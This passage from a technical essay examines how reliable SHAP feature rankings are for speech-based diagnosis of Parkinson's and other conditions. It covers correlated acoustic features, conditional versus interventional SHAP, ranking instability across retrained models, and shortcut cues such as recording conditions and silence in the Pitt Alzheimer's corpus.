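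Their second experiment is more informative because the correct genes were known independently of either version of SHAP. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a LASSO model to predict the response and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP value. At every position in the list, more of the 40 genes had appeared in the conditional ranking than in the interventional one. LASSO tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and it may keep the wrong one. Conditional SHAP gives some credit back to the dropped genes.

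A voice study that looks for biomarkers resembles the gene experiment more than the loan one, which is a reason to use conditional SHAP. But "true to the data" overstates what the method does, because it credits a feature for predicting the model's output and doesn't use the diagnosis. If a classifier has learned something irrelevant, conditional SHAP spreads credit over every feature that correlates with it. This can be useful in an audit. When Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, conditional SHAP also gave credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use. Similarly, it could reveal that a voice classifier with no column for sex depends on sex through pitch.

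Kumar and colleagues raise a further objection to the conditional version, which applies directly to the Oxford data. Suppose a model adds up NHR and RAP, both standardised and correlated at 0.5, and a recording has a value of 1 on each. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 1.00. Now the researcher adds DDP to the list of features to explain. Once standardised, DDP is a perfect copy of RAP, and the model's predictions don't change at all. The conditional SHAP values become:

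| Features in the list | NHR | RAP | DDP | RAP + DDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NHR, RAP | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| NHR, RAP, DDP | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.17 |

NHR loses credit because the dataset lists jitter twice, as RAP and DDP. Each of the two has a shorter bar than RAP had alone, but their combined credit is larger. Interventional SHAP would leave NHR and RAP at 1.00 and give DDP zero, as long as the model uses RAP and not DDP.

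*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a third approach, which uses a causal diagram to work out how the other features would change in the real world if one of them changed. This adds little for two jitter measures, because the same vocal fold cycles produce both and neither causes the other. Setting one by hand would leave the other as it was, so the example above would again give 1 and 0. The causal version matters more for pairs such as age and shimmer, where age plausibly influences shimmer.

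### Three models that almost agree

When two features are nearly interchangeable, training can also produce different models that make almost the same predictions. With the same pair of features, one model's output could be twice the first feature, another's twice the second, and a third's their sum. If an output above zero counts as "Parkinson's", the first two models label about 10% of recordings differently, and the third differs from each of them on about 5%. With 31 speakers, as in the Oxford data, that is a difference of one to three people, far too few to tell which model is better.

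The average absolute value of a standardised normal feature is 0.80, which gives these bars:

| Model | Interventional (first, second) | Conditional (first, second) | Pair summed before averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × first | 1.60, 0 | 0.91, 0.76 | 1.60 |
| 2 × second | 0, 1.60 | 0.76, 0.91 | 1.60 |
| First + second | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.83, 0.83 | 1.58 |

When two features measure nearly the same thing, as jitter and RAP do, interventional SHAP can assign the second none, all or half of their combined importance, depending on the model. Each resulting ranking correctly describes its own model. A ranking with jitter high and RAP low shows that the model came to rely on jitter during training, but not that jitter matters in voices and RAP doesn't. Retraining can change which feature the model relies on, and *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) notes that SHAP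 values can change a lot when the model changes slightly.

Conditional SHAP narrows the gap between correlated features' scores but keeps their order within each model, so the top-ranked feature still changes from one model to the next. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove more generally, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, that switching to conditional SHAP doesn't make the ranking stable when the correlated features have equal causal effects.

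The last column, which adds the pair's signed SHAP values before taking absolute values, hardly changes. This is partly because the pair makes up the whole model in this example, so its two SHAP values always add up to the output minus the average output. In a larger classifier, the sum for a family of features is stable only if the models also treat the remaining features alike. Still, the claim that cycle-to-cycle variation matters to this model is much safer than a claim about RAP alone.

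### When a high value seems to point away from illness

Overlap can also reverse the apparent direction of a feature. If a model's score is three times APQ minus shimmer, with the two features again standardised and correlated at 0.95, a recording with both at 1 has a score of 2. The interventional SHAP values are +3 for APQ and −1 for shimmer. High shimmer therefore appears on the left of the beeswarm, and it looks as if a rough voice is evidence against the disease.

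But people with high shimmer get high scores from this model. A recording whose shimmer is one standard deviation above average has an expected APQ of 0.95, so its expected score is 3 × 0.95 − 1 = 1.85. The minus sign means that the score falls if shimmer rises while APQ stays the same, which rarely happens in real voices. The score can also be written as 2 × APQ + (APQ − shimmer), so it depends mostly on how high APQ is and slightly on how high APQ is relative to shimmer.

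Conditional SHAP gives +1.10 for APQ and +0.90 for shimmer on the same recording. The positive value for shimmer matches the pattern across speakers, but it does not show that the model subtracts shimmer.

A model may give two similar features weights of opposite sign for a good reason, because the difference between them may carry information of its own. For example, a suppressor variable cancels noise in another feature. Opposite signs can also arise by chance. In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.95 between two features makes the standard error of each weight about 3.2 times as large as for unrelated features, so in a small sample one of the two weights can easily come out negative.

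### The shimmer puzzle in the Oxford data

The random forest of Xu and colleagues may be an example. Its SHAP values link lower shimmer and lower jitter with Parkinson's, but the patients in the same paper have higher averages on both:

| Feature | Healthy (average) | Parkinson's (average) | SHAP reading: Parkinson's is likelier when the value is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shimmer | 0.018 | 0.034 | lower |
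| Jitter | 0.004 | 0.007 | lower |
| APQ (11-point) | 0.013 | 0.028 | higher |
| NHR | 0.011 | 0.029 | higher |

A few extreme patients don't explain the difference in averages, because the medians that Das and colleagues report for the dataset differ in the same direction (0.028 against 0.017 for shimmer). Swapping the two classes in the plot by mistake wouldn't explain the puzzle either. That would have reversed the direction of every feature, but APQ, NHR, DFA and most of the others match the direction of the group averages.

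Overlap with APQ may explain this. Xu and colleagues filtered the features by correlation and then by LASSO, yet both shimmer and the 11-point APQ survived, and they report that the remaining features are highly correlated and reflect the same underlying properties. A forest has no weights with which to subtract one feature from another, but its splits can have an equivalent effect. Among the recordings that a split groups together for high APQ, those with lower shimmer may more often be from patients. Jitter could be affected in the same way by spread1 and spread2, two other measures of pitch variation that stayed in the model.

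The published figures don't show whether the forest learned that APQ is high relative to shimmer in Parkinson's. If it did, the ratio of APQ to shimmer should be higher in patients. The ratio of the averages is higher in patients (0.82, against 0.72 in healthy speakers), but the ratio of the medians is slightly lower (0.76 against 0.78). The data include only eight healthy people, so the characteristics of one or two voices could also have produced the pattern. A direct check would be to retrain the forest without APQ and see whether shimmer's effect changes direction. A dependence plot of shimmer, with the dots coloured by APQ, would also help.

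The contradictory result for average pitch is probably just a misprint. The list of SHAP directions includes average F0 twice, once as high and once as low, but omits the lowest F0, one of the eleven correlated variables named elsewhere in the paper. If the second entry should be the lowest F0, the forest links Parkinson's with a high average and a low minimum. Patients had a lower average (145 Hz against 182 Hz), so that would be a third reversal between overlapping features.

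### Keeping one feature per family

The simplest remedy is to group the features by correlation and keep one from each group before training. This stops SHAP from splitting credit arbitrarily among correlated features, but judging by the result of Rahmatallah and colleagues, it may not raise accuracy.

When a filter removes highly correlated features, the one it keeps represents the whole group. If RAP is the only jitter measure left, a long bar for RAP is evidence about the jitter family, and any of the others might have done as well. Filtering also discards any information in the difference between two measures. In the invented case where the right score is three times APQ minus shimmer, a model with APQ alone can reproduce 97.7% of the variation in that score, so removing shimmer loses a small amount of information. The cut-off is also arbitrary, because a filter at 0.95 leaves a pair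 with a correlation of 0.94 untouched.

Essam, Balat and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive regression model for Parkinson's disease diagnosis from speech signals*, applied this remedy to 5,875 home recordings from 42 patients. They grouped the features into three clusters, kept the feature in each that was most informative about disease severity, and split the data by patient. The model explained 99.9% of the variation in a clinical score of motor symptoms among the test patients. This is weak evidence for the remedy, because it is hard to believe that a few voice measures could predict the scores of new patients so well when linear models in the same study, with a different selection method, explained about 13%. Information may have leaked despite the split by patient. For instance, the dataset holds both a motor score and a total score that includes it, and a model given one as an input could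 easily predict the other.

### Explaining families instead of features

A researcher can also keep the classifier and change the explanation. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) uses the Shapley formula for single features but treats each family of features as one player, so the features in a family become known or unknown together. The 22 Oxford columns form six families, which reduces the number of sets to evaluate from 4.2 million to 64. All 64 can be evaluated, so there is no need to sample them.

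Grouping also keeps interventional SHAP from combining one person's RAP with another's DDP, because all the jitter columns in an artificial row now come from the same person. The software can still pair jitter from a very rough voice with HNR from a clear one.

Adding up the SHAP values of a group's members generally gives a different result from treating the group as one player. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two results agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are independent of one another. In the example with NHR, RAP and DDP, adding up the conditional values gave the jitter family 1.17, while treating RAP and DDP as one player gives it 1.00, the same as it would get without the duplicate.

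Someone has to choose the groups, and Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for doing so. They suggest grouping features by meaning (all shimmer measures together) or by statistical dependence. Aas and colleagues used dependence to cluster 28 features of bank accounts into 12 groups, with a rank correlation that also detects curved relationships. They point out that a group can belong in the top ten even when none of its features does, because the credit is divided among them.

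Grouping doesn't settle which version of SHAP to use, because the groups may still be correlated with one another. For one customer in the bank data, group 12 raised the predicted risk of default the most according to conditional SHAP but lowered it the most according to ordinary KernelSHAP.

The Owen value divides the credit among the groups first and then among the members of each group, as *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains. The members' shares add up to the group's Shapley value, for reasons given in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026). In the same example, NHR gets 1.00, and RAP and DDP get 0.50 each. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) note in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that current SHAP software includes the Owen value, but that its usefulness depends critically on how the user defines the groups.

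Neither method makes the order within a family reliable. For the three linear models above, interventional Owen values are identical to the ordinary SHAP values, so the second feature again gets all, none or half of the credit. A chart with one bar per family shows less detail, but for near-duplicates it omits only what can't be determined from the data.

### Estimating the conditional values

Conditional SHAP requires an estimate of how the features vary together. Aas and colleagues offer several methods, including one that assumes a multivariate normal distribution and one that gives more weight to training recordings that resemble the one being explained. They recommend combining these two because the weighting method worked well when only a few features were known and the normal distribution method worked well when many were.

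Their simulations had 2,000 training cases and no more than ten features. A normal distribution for the 22 Oxford columns has 253 variances and covariances, and the data to estimate them come from 31 people. The formula for the conditional averages also requires the inverse of the known features' covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when those features include both RAP and DDP. In the stored data, rounding keeps the two columns from being exact multiples, so software may still return an answer, but a very unstable one. A researcher has to drop DDP and DDA before using the formula.

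The path-dependent form of TreeSHAP is no substitute. In simulations by Aas and colleagues, its error with the ten skewed features was 1.18, about the same as ordinary KernelSHAP's, and it did worse than KernelSHAP when normally distributed features were highly correlated.

Chen and colleagues found a faster way to get a similar result in their gene experiment. They replaced LASSO with Elastic Net, a regression that also penalises large weights, so it tends to share weight among correlated features. Interventional SHAP then recovered more of the true genes than it had with LASSO. Computing the conditional values had taken six hours on a laptop, whereas tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. The method suits linear models, and Chen and colleagues leave open how well either approach works for other models.

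### Turning overlapping features into independent ones

Making the features independent removes the dispute between the two versions of SHAP. For two standardised features with a normal distribution, this takes only a change of columns: one for their average and one for their difference. The four models of this section then have these bars, whichever version of SHAP the researcher uses:

| Model | Average of the two | Difference between the two |
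| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × first | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| 2 × second | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| First + second | 1.58 | 0 |
| 3 × first − second | 1.58 | 0.50 |

All four models depend mainly on the average, and to the same extent, which was impossible to see from the original columns. The last model also uses the difference more than the others do, and its puzzling minus sign reflects only that.

With a pair like APQ and shimmer, a reader can still make sense of both new columns. With 22 features, the usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which mixes all the features in each component, and a component that combines 30% shimmer, 20% HNR and a little pitch has no clinical name. Another set of speakers would also give different components. The components are uncorrelated, but unless the features are normally distributed, they can still depend on one another in ways that a correlation doesn't detect.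 Applying PCA within each family, so that the jitter columns become an overall jitter level and a few remaining components, keeps the names readable but doesn't remove the correlations between families.

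## Would the ranking come out the same if the study were repeated?

A published SHAP ranking comes from one sample of speakers, one training run and one run of the SHAP software. Repeating any of these can change the order of the bars. Researchers can measure each source of change by repeating one step and keeping the others fixed:

| What changes | How to measure the effect |
| --- | --- |
| The people in the study | Resample the speakers, retrain and recompute the bars |
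| The training seed and settings | Keep the data, retrain with new random seeds or slightly different settings |
| The background data | Keep the model, draw new background recordings |
| KernelSHAP's random choice of feature sets | Keep the model and the background, run KernelSHAP again |

TreeSHAP avoids the last of these, and its path-dependent form avoids the last two. Every study depends on which people took part.

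Two common measures of the change are Spearman's rank correlation and the flip rate. Spearman's correlation compares two whole rankings and is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The flip rate is how often a given pair of features swaps places, and a rate of 50% means either order is equally likely.

### Resampling people, not recordings

Few researchers can recruit a second group of patients just to check a ranking. The usual substitute is the bootstrap. Researchers draw speakers at random from the original study, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, so some speakers appear more than once and others not at all. They then retrain the model on the new sample and recompute the SHAP ranking, and they repeat the whole process a few hundred times. If jitter ranks between 2nd and 15th in the middle 95% of the repeats, that range is the 95%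 confidence interval for its rank.

Each speaker has to bring all of their recordings along. Two recordings of one person resemble each other, so the 195 recordings in the Oxford data hold much less information than recordings of 195 people would. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent recordings:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recordings, $m$ is the number per speaker and $r$ is the correlation between two recordings of the same speaker. With six recordings per speaker and an $r$ of 0.8, the 195 recordings carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. An interval that treats all 195 as independent would be less than half as wide as it should be.

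Resampling recordings also leaves the set of speakers almost unchanged. A person with six recordings has only a 0.23% chance of being left out of a sample of 195 recordings, so about 98% of samples contain all eight healthy speakers. The interval therefore can't show how the ranking would change with different healthy speakers. If the researcher instead resamples people within each diagnosis, a typical sample contains about five of the eight healthy speakers. The ranking may then vary a lot between samples, and a wide interval is appropriate because the dataset has so few healthy people.

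If the bootstrap draws a speaker twice, that speaker must not end up in both the training and the test data. The simplest way to prevent this is to compute the bars on the speakers that the sample left out.

### Why boosting favours one of two near-copies

Retraining a model on the same people can change the SHAP ranking. Boosted models such as XGBoost are especially prone to this when features overlap, because each new tree fits the errors that the earlier trees left.

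A simplified version, in which each step adds a small multiple of one feature instead of a tree, shows what goes wrong. Suppose jitter and RAP are standardised and correlated at 0.95. In this sample, jitter has a covariance of 0.50 with the errors and RAP has 0.48, a gap that could easily be chance. Boosting picks jitter. Adding an amount $s$ of jitter lowers jitter's remaining covariance by $s$, but it also lowers RAP's by $0.95s$, because RAP holds nearly the same information. RAP becomes the better choice only when

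$$0.48 - 0.95s > 0.50 - s, \quad \text{so} \quad s > 0.40$$

By then jitter's remaining covariance is down to 0.10, which leaves little for RAP to explain. If training stops here, RAP's bar has zero length. If it runs to the end, the weights are 0.45 for jitter and 0.05 for RAP. A 4% difference in covariance, which another sample could easily have reversed, has become a ninefold difference in bar length. The weight jitter gains before RAP gets any equals the initial gap in covariance divided by one minus the correlation, so it grows as the features become more alike.

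*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* names this effect and suggests that it also arises because a partly fitted feature keeps a slight advantage in the remaining errors. The simplified version doesn't behave this way, since extra steps let RAP catch up a little. But in the researchers' simulations with real trees, credit within a group of five equally important features became more concentrated as trees were added. They present the mechanism as a hypothesis that fits these experiments.

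The main simulation had 5,000 cases and 50 features in ten groups of five. It was run 50 times with new data, and stability was measured as the average rank correlation between pairs of runs. When features in the same group had a correlation of 0.9, the best of 30 tuned XGBoost models had a stability of 0.958. A single model with about 15,000 trees had the lowest stability of all the methods, at 0.938. Averaging the SHAP values of 30 models that differed only in their random seeds gave 0.977.

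### The breast cancer results

The differences were much larger on real data. The Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset has 569 cases and 30 measurements of cell nuclei, and 21 pairs of measurements have correlations above 0.9. Its radius, perimeter and area measurements overlap much as the jitter columns do in a voice dataset.

| Explained model or models | Stability |
| --- | --- |
| Best of 30 tuned XGBoost models | 0.376 |
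| Best of 200 tuned XGBoost models | 0.339 |
| Average over models with different seeds | 0.862 |
| Average over models chosen to differ (DASH) | 0.925 |
| Random forest | 0.922 |

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) is the researchers' own method. It trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings, limiting each tree to 10% to 50% of the features. It keeps the models whose validation scores are close to the best, selects up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values for each recording. Averaging largely cancels out the models' arbitrary choices between nearly identical features. Tuning more models and keeping only the best one didn't help, because the best model changed from one repeat to the next.

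All 50 repeats on the breast cancer data used the same split of the same patients, so the 0.925 predicts what would happen if the team retrained on its own data, not what another hospital would find. A separate simulation crossed seven datasets with seven training seeds to distinguish variation due to training from variation due to the data. Averaging cut the variation due to training by 86% but the variation due to the data by only 31%. Those datasets had 5,000 cases each, and a study of 31 people would have far more variation due to the data.

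The random forest in the table was stable without extra steps because a forest already averages independent trees. In the simulations, however, its top features changed between repeats even though its overall stability was high (0.978). The overlap between the top five features of two repeats was 0.375 for the forest and 0.863 for DASH. Readers mostly look at the top of a ranking, and a correlation over the whole list is a poor measure of how stable the top is.

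### One large ensemble or many models?

According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Paillard and co-authors (2025) recommend the opposite: explaining one large ensemble instead of combining the explanations of several models. Their reason is that one ensemble has one consistent explanation. This makes sense for a clinic that uses a single XGBoost model, because the average explanation from 30 other models doesn't describe the one that scores its patients.

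In the simulations, adding trees to a single XGBoost model was not enough to make its SHAP rankings more stable. With 2,000 trees, its stability was 0.956, about the same as an ordinary tuned model's, and with 15,000 trees it was lower.

The two recommendations are closely related, though. SHAP values are additive, so averaging the SHAP values of 30 models gives exactly the SHAP values of a combined model that averages their outputs, as long as the background data and output scale are the same. The match is no longer exact if the researcher averages the bar heights (mean absolute SHAP values) instead of the signed values. A clinic that used the combined model would have one ensemble to explain and a steadier ranking. The deciding factor is whether the trees learned independently or one after another.

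### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues, who list themselves as independent researchers, prove that no single ranking can have all of three desirable properties when features are collinear (strongly correlated with one another):

- **Faithful.** It puts one feature above another whenever the model's bar for it is longer.
- **Stable.** It is the same ranking for every model that the training procedure might produce.
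- **Complete.** It orders every pair, with no ties.

The proof needs one premise, called the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, some model has a longer bar for the first and another has a longer bar for the second. Suppose model A has a longer bar for jitter and model B has a longer bar for RAP. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say jitter above RAP. A stable ranking then puts jitter above RAP for model B too. But a ranking faithful to model B has to put RAP above jitter, which is a contradiction.

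The researchers checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, and it is correct. But the conclusion follows almost directly from the premise, since one list obviously can't match two models that order a pair of features differently. The theorem is informative only to the extent that the premise holds for real models.

According to Caraker and colleagues, two features are equally likely to rank in either order if they are interchangeable in the population and the training procedure treats all columns alike. RAP and DDP meet this condition, since DDP is three times RAP and a tree's splits don't depend on a feature's scale. Local jitter and RAP are only similar, so one may carry more information about the disease, and most retrained models might then agree on the order.

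The premise also holds if only one model in a thousand ranks the features in a different order. The theorem applies to that case just as it does to an even split, although a reader would be right to ignore such a rare difference. So the practical question is how often the order changes.

Anyone who accepts the premise has to give up one of the properties. Researchers who present a bar plot of a single model give up stability, usually without mentioning it. Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness instead, by averaging over models and reporting ties between features whose order changes from model to model. In a voice study, this could mean writing "the jitter measures rank between third and seventh, in no reliable order".

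### How often do pairs swap?

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the breast cancer data and counted how often features swapped places in the SHAP ranking. In this dataset's feature names, "worst" means the average of the three largest values in an image.

| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
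| Worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

The flip rate doesn't simply follow the correlation, because the two features also need to be about equally important. In a simulated credit dataset, income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 and never swapped, because one clearly dominated. If $\Delta$ is the average difference between two bars over many retrained models, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference, the expected flip rate is

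$$\text{flip rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With average bars of 0.060 and 0.050 and a standard deviation of 0.010, the order reverses in 16% of retrained models. With a standard deviation of 0.005, it reverses in about 2%. Across 1,325 pairs from six datasets, the formula was accurate when $\Delta$ was at least half of $\sigma$. Below that it predicted too many swaps (40%, when the actual rate was 18%).

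The 48% is partly inflated because each new seed also changed which patients were in the test set. With a fixed test set, 102 of the 435 pairs had a flip rate above 10%, down from 162.

Averaging doesn't always settle the order, either. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was still 29.8% when each ranking averaged 25 models. It fell to zero at 50, but the researchers had only 50 models, so there was no second ranking to compare with the first. The final averages were 0.940 and 0.901. If it takes dozens of models to detect a difference in importance, that difference is hardly worth reporting.

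A flip rate of zero can also result from training without randomness. XGBoost uses randomness only when it trains each tree on a random subset of the rows or columns. Without this setting, all 50 models gave the same ranking whatever the seed. The choice between nearly identical features is just as arbitrary, but retraining with new seeds can't reveal it.

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. This happened in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more. The Oxford data, with 22 features including five versions of jitter, would be in the second group.

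A single unstable pair is enough to count a dataset as unstable, so the 68% doesn't mean that most rankings are mostly wrong. The researchers call it a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often miss a pair whose true flip rate is just over 10%. But 20 models can also wrongly flag a pair whose true rate is below 10%. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has about a 7.5% chance of showing three or more swaps, and a dataset with dozens of correlated pairs is more likely to have at least one flagged this way.

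The survey's closest match to voice data is a group of nine healthcare-related datasets, one of them on Parkinson's. Six of the nine were unstable.

### New answers from the same model

SHAP can also change its answer when the model stays the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, trained one model per dataset and ran KernelSHAP on it five times, each time with a new random background of 100 cases. They then compared every two runs for every test case. The model here was a neural network for tabular data:

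| Dataset | Test cases | Features | Two runs name different top features | Top feature not the same in all five runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give Me Some Credit (loans) | 9,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 67.7% |
| German Credit (loans) | 198 | 16 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 8 | 5.9% | 11.4% |

KernelSHAP had enough samples to evaluate every set of Give Me Some Credit's ten features, so the changes in ranking there came from the background data. The features' SHAP values for individual applicants were often small and close together, so a slight shift could reorder them. The top three features differed between two runs in 49% of comparisons with 100 background cases and in 19% with 1,600.

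These percentages describe explanations of single predictions. A bar plot averages over many recordings, which removes part of the noise. Caraker and colleagues tested bar-plot rankings on the breast cancer data. When they ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, with backgrounds of 50 cases, 11% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 87% when they retrained the network instead.

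Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining generally mattered more than rerunning SHAP on their two smaller datasets and less on their two larger ones. Most voice datasets are small, so their rankings probably depend more on who was recorded and on the training run than on the SHAP run.

Hwang and colleagues found that repeated runs agreed much better when the background data were summarised with k-means. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features then differed from those obtained with the full background in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For a decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with an ordinary random background. The summary changes the background that SHAP compares predictions against in nearly the same way each time, so repeated runs can agree on a ranking that differs from the full-background one.

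### Comparing published Parkinson's rankings

Published rankings for Parkinson's disease disagree with each other, and it is tempting to read this as instability:

| Study | Speakers and speech | Features in the model | Model | Features at the top or singled out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | 31 people, held vowels (Oxford data) | 11, no MFCCs | Random forest | 11-point APQ, DFA, NHR |
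| Rahman and colleagues | 726 people, sentences | At most 52 | XGBoost | Variation of one MFCC |
| Vizza and colleagues | 122 people, vowels and running speech | 28 | XGBoost | Mean and median MFCC |

The studies by Xu and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues differ too much in method to show whether a ranking would repeat. Xu and colleagues couldn't have ranked an MFCC first, because the Oxford data contain none. The two studies also used different speakers and speech, and Xu and colleagues split their data by recording, while Rahman and colleagues split theirs by person. Any of these differences could change the ranking even if training gave the same result every time.

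Two studies of the Oxford data would have the same problem if one used XGBoost on all 22 columns and the other a random forest on a filtered list. To find out how stable a ranking of the Oxford data is, a researcher would need to hold the method fixed:

1. Draw 23 patients and eight healthy people with replacement, taking all of each person's recordings.
2. Train 30 models on this sample with different random seeds.
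3. Compute SHAP values for the speakers whom the sample left out, always with the same output scale and the same rule for choosing the background.
4. Average the signed SHAP values over the 30 models, then compute the bars.
5. Repeat this 200 times and report the range of ranks for each feature and each family.

This takes 6,000 training runs, which a laptop can easily handle with so little data. The ranges will probably be wide for single features and narrower for whole families, because when the model switches between near-identical features, the family's net contribution changes much less than each feature's share.

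### Two voice studies that tested stability

For *SHAP-Based Identification of Potential Acoustic Biomarkers in Patients with Post-Thyroidectomy Voice Disorder* (2025), Celepli, Bigat and colleagues recorded 126 patients holding "aah" and "ee" sounds before thyroid surgery and four to six weeks afterwards. They trained classifiers to tell the 126 earlier recordings from the 126 later ones. They repeated the analysis 100 times, each time with a new random 80/20 split, a new LASSO feature selection and new SHAP values.

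The researchers included a feature in the SHAP heatmaps if LASSO selected it in more than 75% of the 100 repeats. They then called a feature stable if its average SHAP values were large and similar in the training and test sets, counting only models with an AUC of at least 0.80. Cepstral peak prominence on both vowels and HNR on "aah" met both criteria.

Redoing the feature selection in every repeat is good practice, and few voice studies do it. But both checks are weaker evidence of a repeatable ranking than they seem. Any two of the 100 training sets share most of their recordings, so the rankings vary much less across the repeats than they would across 100 new groups of patients. Agreement between training and test SHAP values is mainly a check for overfitting, since it shows that the model behaves similarly on recordings it has and hasn't seen.

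The 75% rule also works against features with near-copies. The study's feature list included three versions of jitter and three of shimmer. If LASSO kept one jitter measure in every repeat but alternated evenly among the three, none of them would reach 75%, even though jitter was selected every time. Cepstral peak prominence had only one column per vowel, so it did not have this problem.

The same study shows how repeats can produce misleading confidence intervals. Its best model had a test AUC of 81.2 out of 100, with an interval of 80.0 to 82.4. That interval describes the uncertainty in the average over 100 splits of the same patients. Running 10,000 splits would make it ten times narrower without adding any patients. The standard deviation between splits, 6.2 points, gives a better idea of how much the result depends on who is in the test set.

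In *Low-burden speech-based screening of depressive symptoms using ultra-short speech samples*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the ranking depends on what people talk about. They recorded 143 people aged 18 to 22, about half of them with mild to moderate depressive symptoms, in four tasks: reading a passage, describing recent days, and recalling their saddest and happiest memories of the past two weeks. For each task, they trained a random forest on one-second segments with 592 features and computed a SHAP ranking.

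The rank correlations between tasks were 0.955 to 0.959, but the tasks agreed less on the top-ranked features. The reading task shared 13 or 14 of its top 20 features with each of the other three tasks, and those three shared 15 to 18 with one another. Twelve features were in the top 20 for all four tasks.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model detects stable, clinically meaningful signs of depressive symptoms rather than quirks of a task. The evidence supports only the claim that the signs are not quirks of a task, because the same 143 people, with the same labels, spoke in all four tasks. If the group with symptoms happened to have deeper voices, for instance, the same features would rank higher in every task. A useful control would be to shuffle the labels between people, keep each person's new label across the four tasks, and recompute the correlations. If they stayed near 0.95,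 the agreement would not be evidence that the model detects depression.

The researchers also tried the same 592 features and type of model on another depression dataset. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.59 on full-length recordings, compared with 0.78 to 0.86 in the original data. A new set of features built for that dataset raised it to at most 0.66. The consistent ranking across tasks therefore did not show that the same features would work as well for other speakers.

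### A stable ranking can be wrong about the disease

A ranking can be stable for reasons other than the disease. Sorting the features alphabetically, for example, would give the same ranking every time.

In an invented study, the patients are 15 years older than the healthy speakers on average, and shimmer rises with age but not with the disease. Shimmer separates the two groups, so it ranks high in nearly every retrained model. Resampling the speakers doesn't fix this, because every new sample has the same age gap. Recruiting 500 more people in the same way or averaging over 30 models would make shimmer's first place even more secure.

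A feature can also respond to the disease and still have an unstable rank. RAP, for example, may move between 3rd and 20th place because some models rely on local jitter instead. This is a reason not to name RAP alone as the important feature, but it is no reason to doubt that irregular vocal fold vibration matters.

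## Could the top features reflect the recording or the speaker instead of the disease?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the diagnosis in one dataset but doesn't come from the disease, such as shimmer when the patients are older than the healthy speakers. Clinical speech data contain many such cues. Patients and volunteers may have spoken into different microphones in different rooms, and a classifier will use whatever separates the two groups.

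If a model uses a recording difference as a shortcut to the diagnosis, SHAP correctly gives that feature large values. Suppose a clinic records its patients in a consulting room with a noisy fan and its healthy volunteers in a quiet office. Both groups would have a harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR) of 20 dB in the office, but the fan doubles the noise energy, which lowers the patients' HNR to 17 dB. A linear model trained on equal numbers of both groups lowers the predicted probability of illness by 0.05 for each extra decibel. The average HNR is 18.5 dB, so the SHAP value for HNR is −0.05 × (17 − 18.5) = +0.075 for each patient and −0.075 for each volunteer.

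The bar for HNR is 0.075 long. It would be the same length if the rooms were identical and the disease lowered HNR by 3 dB, because the calculation uses only the model and the feature values. The model depends on HNR because of the fan, not the disease. If the clinic recorded the volunteers in the consulting room, the model would give them the same probability of illness as the patients.

### Detecting dementia from silence

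A simple way to test whether a classifier relies on recording conditions is to remove the speech and see whether the classifier still works. Liu, Feng and colleagues did this with the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of recordings for detecting Alzheimer's disease, in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's body language.

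In the Pitt corpus, people with and without Alzheimer's describe the Cookie Theft picture. The researchers used transcript timestamps to extract the silent stretches from each recording and joined them into one clip. They then trained wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that takes raw audio as input, to classify the clips, with no participant in both the training and test data. They ran the same test on a Mandarin dataset and on ADReSS and ADReSSo, two subsets of the Pitt corpus that challenge organisers had cleaned by removing noise and evening out the volume.

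| Dataset | Whole recording | Participant's speech | Silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | **98.9%** |
| Pitt, cleaned by Liu and colleagues | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | – | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | – | 61.3% |

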